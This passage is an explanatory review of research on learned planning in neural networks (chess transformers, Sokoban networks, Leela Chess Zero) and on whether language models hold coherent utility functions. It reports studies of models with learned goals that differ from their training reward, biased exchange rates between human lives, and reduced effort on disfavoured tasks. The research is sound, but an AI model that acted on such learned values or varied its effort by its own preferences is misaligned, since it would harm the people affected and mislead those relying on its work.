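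They also describe the largest transformer as playing at grandmaster level, but that claim needs qualifying. The transformer reached 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against programs there. Humans and programs mostly play in separate pools, so the two ratings may not be comparable. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. Strong players who studied the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder, the kind of mistake that looking a few moves ahead would catch.

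The labels caused a problem in winning positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five then have the same label, so the labels don't train the transformer to prefer the faster one. It sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. The undiscounted learner in Murphy's corridor had the same problem, since it could always reach the goal later. To fix this, if the transformer rated its best five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest, so the "searchless" player had some help from search when it was already winning.

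There is a looser sense in which it searches anyway. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe playing from values as emulating a search one move deep, because the program evaluates each legal move before choosing. Their own network, Chessformer, can instead name a move after a single evaluation. It reached 2347 this way, on a scale that fixes the large transformer at 2299, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. It learned from 500 million games that an earlier program had played against itself using search, so it too depends on a planner for its training data. (Whether such networks carry out some kind of look-ahead internally is a separate question, which their playing strength can't settle.)

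### Copying moves or copying evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three kinds of label by training a 9-million-parameter transformer on each. One network learned the value Stockfish gives each move, another learned the value it gives each position, and the third, a clone, learned only Stockfish's best move. The ratings are relative to the clone's.

| Label | Same number of games | Same number of labels |
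|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

Move values do much better in the first column because each position has about 30 legal moves and so supplies 30 times as many labels. When each method gets 40 million labels, move values have no advantage over position values, but the clone is still about 250 points behind.

The likely explanation is that a best-move label doesn't record how much worse the other moves are. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a clone trained on the engine's full distribution over moves would largely catch up, but they didn't test this. Chessformer offers some indirect support. AlphaZero-style training has the policy imitate the search's whole distribution of visits, and Chessformer's policy is only 38 points weaker than the same network playing from values. But the architecture and data also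 differ, so this doesn't isolate the cause.

### Unfamiliar positions

In October 2025, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár reported tests on positions unlike any in training, in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer on Ruoss and colleagues' data, using best-move labels, so their results are for a clone and don't carry over directly to the player rated 2299. From the training data they removed every position with more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, such as three white queens, or with one side's two bishops on the same colour of square. They also let the network choose illegal moves, which Ruoss and colleagues' program couldn't do.

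| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned how the pieces move, not just which moves go with familiar positions. On the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which can't move because that would expose their own king.

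The quality of its moves is harder to judge. An opening position has several good moves, whereas a puzzle usually has one, so a sensible player could often disagree with Stockfish in the opening. Mészáros and colleagues therefore also counted how often the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten, which was 88.8% of the time for the shuffled starting positions. That is not much higher than the roughly 83% expected from choosing at random, because these positions have only about 12 legal moves apart from single-square pawn moves, which neither player makes.

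Complete games are a better test. Chess960 shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns but keeps the same rules and goal, so only the world changes. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the clone finished third of six in a standard chess tournament and fifth in Chess960. The smallest transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues also did much worse at Chess960, with its Lichess rating falling from 2054 to 1539. The clone's Lichess rating hardly differed between the two games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because its human opponents also rely on memorised openings, which don't help in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games.

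Another variant, Horde, changes the goal, and a planner can adapt to a new goal only after someone has programmed that goal into it. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to checkmate a king, and White doesn't have one. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, which has the rules of such variants built in.

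The clone has no component that holds a goal, so nobody could give it the new one. It came last, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Mészáros and colleagues think its play as Black suggests it had learned that capturing pieces is an advantage. But capturing is usually good in ordinary chess too, so a clone that ignored the change would also have won some games. A variant in which each player tries to lose all their pieces would be a harder test, because many moves that are good in ordinary chess would be bad there.

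## Networks that learn to plan without being given a search algorithm

The chess transformers in the last section had no search program, and neither did the delivery robots that learned from reward or copied an expert. The robots clearly don't plan, because all they store is a few numbers or two lines of instructions. It is harder to tell whether a network with many millions of weights plans, because training may have produced weights that compute what would follow each action.

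*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting the result influence what the agent does. This definition doesn't require a separate world model like MuZero's.

### Testing for a plan

Suppose a neural network controls the delivery robot. When the robot is about to take the short cut, an engineer wants to know whether the network has already predicted that the robot will walk in the hall. The engineer can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. The probe might also succeed on a network that had only learned "short cut" and "walk" as two habits.

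A better test is to change the activations so that the probe reads "run" instead of "walk". A robot that plans should now go the long way, because the short cut followed by running is worth only 0.42, compared with 0.6. A robot with two separate habits would still take the short cut.

### A Sokoban player trained on reward

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues trained a network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, which means nobody gave the network a model of the game or trained it to predict the next position. The network uses a 2019 design called DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times,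 and each run is called a tick.

The researchers trained probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, so it had little scope to compute the answer itself. The probes still did far better than similar probes that received the board as input.

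Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of the routes the network is going to use. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change from tick to tick. In one level, the map first showed a box being pushed down a corridor, where it would have blocked the player's way to another box. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one of them going elsewhere.

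The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often several grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which saves work because each search only has to reach the middle. With four options per step and a route of ten steps, a search from one end may have to consider about a million sequences, while two five-step searches consider about 2,000 in total.

To test whether the maps affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the activation pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the intervention with random patterns of similar strength.

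| Layer changed | Player's route: learned patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: learned patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked fairly often, so the learned patterns' success rates alone exaggerate their effect. But the learned patterns still worked much more often than the random ones, especially in the third layer. The network also had to find the rest of the long route itself, which would be surprising if the maps were only a by-product of decisions made elsewhere.

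Extra time helps the network too. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its maps became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks, although nothing on the board had changed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for this design, the proportion of levels solved rises by 4.7% if the network processes the first observation ten times. The network became able to benefit from extra time at about the same stage of training as its maps became accurate.

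*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a DRC network that sometimes takes extra time without being forced to, by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. A score for the accuracy of its plan rose by 0.96% per step during these circles, compared with 0.60% at other times.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of another DRC network and found that they often didn't need probes. Many of the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square, represent movement in a single direction. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

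The weights between these channels extend a route by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Because the weights represent where a box ends up after a push, they contain part of a model of the game. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

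This explains how the network can drop a bad route, a behavior Bush and colleagues had shown mostly through examples. Taufeeque's team also tested whether the network depends on these channels. Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that represent routes reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the team also cleared a random 37 of the route channels, which still reduced the proportion by 41.3%.

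The same work supports the worry about probes. Changing the channels for the player's movement made the network take a different action 53.2% of the time, while changing the activations identified by an earlier probe did so only 20.7% of the time. For box movements, the figures were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

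The mechanism is fairly general within Sokoban. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. But a model of where boxes go would not help with delivering parcels or playing chess. The network's design also suits Sokoban unusually well, because it gives each square its own memory and applies the same rules to every square. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a more ordinary type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

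### Look-ahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence came from Leela Chess Zero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the program's tree search and studied the network that proposes moves. The network had learned to imitate an earlier version's search results, so its training data included the moves those searches favoured but not the steps that led to them.

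The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each puzzle has one best line of play, and the experiment tested whether the network represents the third move in that line, the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. A probe predicted this move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe alone doesn't explain the higher accuracy.

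The network has separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers can alter one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on the square where the third move would land with activations from a slightly different position. Doing this in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They also altered squares with no obvious role in the puzzle. Even the most influential of these in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

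They then found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this one number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They also blocked the information the network could use to work out what the piece would do after the third move, such as give checkmate. This changed the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the same information for other types of piece had little effect.

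These results show that the network uses information about a later move to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it also compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network favoured about equally. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. Cruz also found signs of the fifth move and faint signs of the seventh.

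The opponent's replies are an exception. Probes can read them, but changing the activations on their squares has no significant direct effect. This is puzzling because an ordinary search depends heavily on those replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may simply be obvious in these puzzles.

The mechanism also varies with the position. The connection described above matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. This could mean that the network has learned several specialised forms of look-ahead, or that it recognises complicated patterns in which certain squares are important. Cruz says the evidence isn't enough to tell which.

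### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose badly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 such cases and found the same signs of look-ahead as in the puzzles the network solves, though somewhat weaker.

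In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but with the same change the network also solved about a third of another set of puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bolder play on puzzles that reward it.

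In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a program that compared the two estimates would have picked the correct move. Look-ahead can therefore influence a network's choice without determining it, and a network may plan more in some decisions than in others.

### Search outside and inside a language model

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to add search to a language model. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters entirely on written records of chess and three other board games. Given a chess position, the model can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and predict the position that results. It learned to make these estimates from the evaluations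 of Stockfish, a chess engine.

In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and asks the model for positions and values. The model doesn't need any further training. Its chess rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. Under the usual Elo formula, the strongest version would score about 84% against the model alone. (The ratings with search are only rough, because the scale comes from fast games and these versions are too slow to play them.)

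In internal search, the model itself writes out a search tree before naming its move. Schultz and colleagues taught it to do this by training it further on examples, 40% of which were searches written out as text. The searches went up to three moves deep and used values from Stockfish. In one position, the trained model first rates a move to d6 highest, but after extending three lines by one move in writing, it switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

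The model played better when it wrote larger trees, though the researchers stopped these games once either side had a decisive advantage, because the training examples hadn't taught the model to win quickly. Unlike external search, this approach doesn't need a separate program to run the search. But the model had thousands of examples of the search procedure to copy, while the Sokoban network had only rewards and Leela's network had only the results of searches.

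A written search is easier to inspect than activations, but as with activations, an engineer still has to test whether it causes the model's choice. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and writes "short cut 0.74, long way 0.6" before choosing the short cut. An engineer could change 0.74 to 0.42 and let the model continue. If it still chose the short cut, the written calculation would not have determined its choice.

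### Prediction without a utility function

None of these results shows that a network contains a utility function. Bush and colleagues changed which squares the Sokoban network was going to use. In the delivery problem, this is like changing "walk" to "run", which alters the predicted events but not the value of any ending. To find a utility, researchers would have to change the value the network assigns to a result without changing its predictions, as an engineer does by editing the planning robot's utility for "late".

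Taufeeque and colleagues come closest to finding something like this. They compare the numbers in the route channels to Q-values, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network usually takes the route with the strongest values. They also claim that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimiser, with a learned value function that differs from its training reward.

Each step in training reduces the network's reward by 0.1, so a true Q-value would be lower for a longer route, but the numbers in the route channels don't fall with length. The network still tends to take the shorter route, because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

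This is strong evidence that the network searches for routes, but weaker evidence that it has a utility function, because the numbers rank directions at individual squares rather than outcomes. The network prefers short routes because of the timing of its search, so these channels contain no penalty for each step that an engineer could edit to remove the preference.

Leela's network, by contrast, has an explicit estimate of the chance of winning, but another part of the network proposes moves, and these can conflict with the estimate. Sandmann and colleagues think the network's overly cautious mistakes come from a habit that works well in ordinary positions and carries over to positions where it doesn't. For the puzzles they studied, they reject the explanation that the network values safety as well as winning, because a full search of the kind the network was trained to imitate would have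 put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move.

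## Whether language models have utility functions

The results of chess games provide an outside standard for the estimates of Leela's network, but nobody has defined what winning would mean for a language model, which answers questions about almost anything. Researchers therefore use the method that the builder used with the delivery client. They ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for utilities that fit the answers.

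### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method on a large scale. In each question, they described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It had to answer with a single letter. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. A model may favour one letter whatever it stands for, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. Its answers to the same question also vary, so they asked each version ten times.

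Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak in 9 of 10 answers when the horse is option A, and in 7 of 10 when it is option B. That makes 16 out of 20, or 80%. The Thurstonian formula turns this percentage into a difference in utility. It treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that the outcome with the higher draw wins:

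P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If both standard deviations are 1, a probability of 80% requires a gap of 0.84 × √2 ≈ 1.19 between the means. A gap twice as large gives a probability of 95%.

If the model also chooses the kayak over $10 in 80% of answers, the gap between the horse and $10 is 2.38. The utilities then predict that the model will choose the horse over the $10 in 95% of answers. Researchers can leave this pair out when they fit the utilities, then use it to check the prediction. If the model usually took the $10 instead, its preferences would be circular, and no utilities would fit all three pairs.

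Like a reward model's scores, these numbers depend on how consistently the language model chooses, so showing that they agree with utilities measured by gambles requires a further test.

### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, on pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to select which to test next, favouring outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, showed clearer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their answers.

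In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for random preferences. But many of these sets combine outcomes as different as an asteroid impact and a free kayak, which are easy to rank consistently. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of consistency among outcomes that are close in value.

The researchers also tested models on gambles. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1.2 and $0 has −0.4, a coin flip between them should have a utility of 0.4, the average of the two. More capable models came closer to this average, even when the question gave no probabilities and the model had to judge, for example, how likely each candidate was to win an election. This is better evidence of a utility function than a good fit to the rankings, because stretching part of the scale would preserve every ranking, but the gambles'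 utilities would no longer match the averages.

Larger models also tended to value a situation by the outcomes it was likely to lead to, much as the delivery robot values the hall. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

Mazeika and colleagues gave two further reasons to think that the utilities were more than a summary of the models' answers. First, probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations, and in larger models these predictions were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. However, as with the Sokoban network, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Second, when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of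 the time. The ranking therefore partly holds when the question format changes, but answering a hypothetical question is very different from acting on a preference.

The most widely troubling results were exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's utilities valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

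where N is the number of lives saved. Suppose two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by 0.69. With a = 1, one life in the favoured country is worth two in the other. With a = 0.3, the same difference makes it worth ten, because exp(0.69 / 0.3) ≈ 10. An extreme exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that its answers depend only weakly on the number of lives.

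### Better and worse versions of an outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to represent a fixed set of choices with a utility function. This is related to the objection that utility functions are trivial if they may score anything. Their paper tests whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. One ladder might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. People revised faulty ladders, and another language model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the steps, which left 100 ladders. Each model tested then compared every step with the same 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven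 versions of an outcome over one statement.

A curve passes if its win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, a curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fails because of the small drop from 50% to 48%, although a steadily rising curve would fit these rates well. If each of the six changes between steps had an independent 10% chance of being a drop, only 53% of curves would pass.

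The ladder test is also stricter than a utility fit about what the model prefers, because a utility fit can give each outcome any number. A model that consistently preferred a poor generator to an excellent one could have a perfect utility fit, but it would fail the ladder test.

The table shows the models that the researchers tested both with and without written reasoning. "Passed" is the share of curves that never fell. "Trend" is the share of curves in which the steps had a statistically detectable effect on the model's choices.

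| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

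GPT-5.4 without reasoning passed on only 41.3% of curves, yet it chose the better of two steps 99.0% of the time when it compared them directly. If one utility function had produced all its answers, the better step should also have done at least as well as the worse one against every other statement.

The failures were mostly local. Averaged over all models, knowing the step helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of the ladders. The models therefore responded to improvements in a broadly sensible way but did not keep all seven versions in order.

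A high score doesn't always show that a model's choices responded to the improvements. If a model chooses every version of the generator over an asteroid impact, the generator's win rate is 100% at all seven steps and the curve passes. Those choices are reasonable, but they don't show how the model ranks the versions. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but it also had notably flat curves and the fewest detectable trends. Reasoning also reduced the share of detectable trends in all six models, so some of its benefit may have come from making choices more one-sided.

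The test can also be too strict. GLM-4.5's base version, which was trained only to predict text, passed on only 10.1% of curves even though 87.4% had a trend. Ajayi and colleagues scored this version from its exact probabilities, so a tiny dip could cause a failure. The other models answered with letters, at a setting that makes them mostly repeat the same answer. This produces many ties, which count as passes. The gap between the base model and the others may therefore exaggerate the difference in coherence.

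Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. They don't contradict the earlier finding that utilities fit larger models better, because the measure is different.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models do worst on religion and personal freedom because their training text contains real disagreements about these subjects. That may be right, but the study had only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

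### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model can rank outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting anything it does outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer.

They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains: religions, animals, countries and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and none of the 28 fits fell below 0.889. According to the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, many of the preferences were unsurprising, such as saving elephants over cockroaches, but others were disturbing, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

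The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model produced one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing the outcomes. The experiment covered 8,400 pairs.

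The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small one. Larger gaps in utility didn't increase the share of wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. The appeals for effort show that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it.

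If effort had no downside and both outcomes were better than none, a maximiser of expected utility would do its best for either, not just the one it preferred. This can't explain the whole result, because the models weren't always doing their best. The prompts without an appeal for effort already included a promise to fund treatment at a children's hospital, which most of the models would presumably rank highly, and adding the appeal still improved the work. Replacing the hospital with each model's own preferred outcomes didn't help (48.6% of comparisons won).

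Harmful outcomes did affect the work, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not for their fitted utilities. In three of the four domains, by contrast, the less preferred outcome still involved saving people or animals. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a model might put in less effort for an outcome it ranks very low.

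The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, or treated the competition as fiction. That would explain the lack of effort, but it would limit what we can learn from the original questionnaire, since its outcomes are just as hypothetical.

### Other ways for a preference to act

A system can have an explicit utility function for a limited set of choices even if offering it a preferred outcome doesn't improve its work. The planning robot would fail Zhou and Ackerman's test because its program uses its utilities to choose a route, and a promise to fund a hospital doesn't affect that calculation. Similarly, someone can prefer jazz to opera and choose concerts accordingly without writing better reports when an employer offers jazz tickets.

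Results from the UK AI Security Institute fit this possibility. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their preferences without being told to. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusal patterns matched their preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Biased advice could matter a great deal in practice, even if the same bias never makes a model work harder.

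The utilities a language model states can also be compared with those implied by its choices under uncertainty. Suppose a model controlling the delivery robot knows the odds for the door and rates a late parcel at 0.8, but still takes the short cut. Its choice implies a utility of at most 0.74 for "late". Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) infer preferences in roughly this way in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They also ask the model for its probabilities, so that they don't mistake an unusual belief for an unusual preference. They found that preferences inferred from choices described models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

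A model's preferences can also differ from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard questionnaires on social preferences with their moves in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. In both settings, they gave almost no weight to inequality between the players.

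*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the context in which a model is deployed changes its preferences between countries. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when they put long software logs before the questions, but those logs are mostly irrelevant to the questions, so they are a weaker test of stability than the different jobs that people give a model.

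### What the fitted numbers describe

Fitted utilities predict models' answers to new questions of the same kind. Their mean accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.944, which would be very unlikely if models answered at random. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed similar across seven languages and several ways of labelling the options, so a bias toward the option labelled A can't explain them.

The forced choice makes preferences look more complete than they may be, because a model that can answer only A or B can't express indifference or reply that the outcomes are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the human judgements that developers use to train AI systems. It adds that forcing a fully rational person to compare incomparable options can make them appear less than rational.

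When two outcomes are close in utility, some models keep choosing the same answer letter, A or B, after the outcomes swap places. Averaging the two orders gives a 50% preference for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because the utilities fit the models' choices much better after averaging. Shopping agents show a similar pattern. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models were sensitive to the order of products that matched on price or rating, and they usually favoured the one they saw second.

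A 50% preference could also reflect a gap in preferences, like that of the delivery client who couldn't decide what "late" was worth. Ladders like those of Ajayi and colleagues could distinguish such a gap from a tie if the first step up was small.

There is good evidence that a fitted utility can belong to a character the model is playing rather than to the network as a whole. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to answer as various American politicians, it produced a different set of utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. Without such an instruction, a model is usually playing the assistant that its developers trained, partly on human preferences.

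Further training can change that assistant's ranking. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But these preferences probably don't come only from developers' training. The GLM-4.5 base model responded to better and worse versions of outcomes before it was trained as an assistant. Mazeika and colleagues also suspect that large models have similar utilities because they learned from similar text.

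The strongest evidence that something inside a model guides its choices comes from changing its activations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, describes probes that predict which of two tasks a model will choose and that revealed a direction in the activations that follows the model's preferences as they change from one prompt to another. According to a summary by MATS, a research and training programme, a probe trained on the helpful assistant can also steer the choices of other characters, including an evil one with largely opposite preferences.

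This resembles editing a number in the planning robot and seeing it change route, and it goes further than finding a utility that fits the answers. It suggests that different characters use some of the same machinery to choose between pairs of tasks, even though their preferences differ. Zhou and Ackerman's results give no reason to assume that this machinery also makes a model work towards the outcomes it ranks highly.
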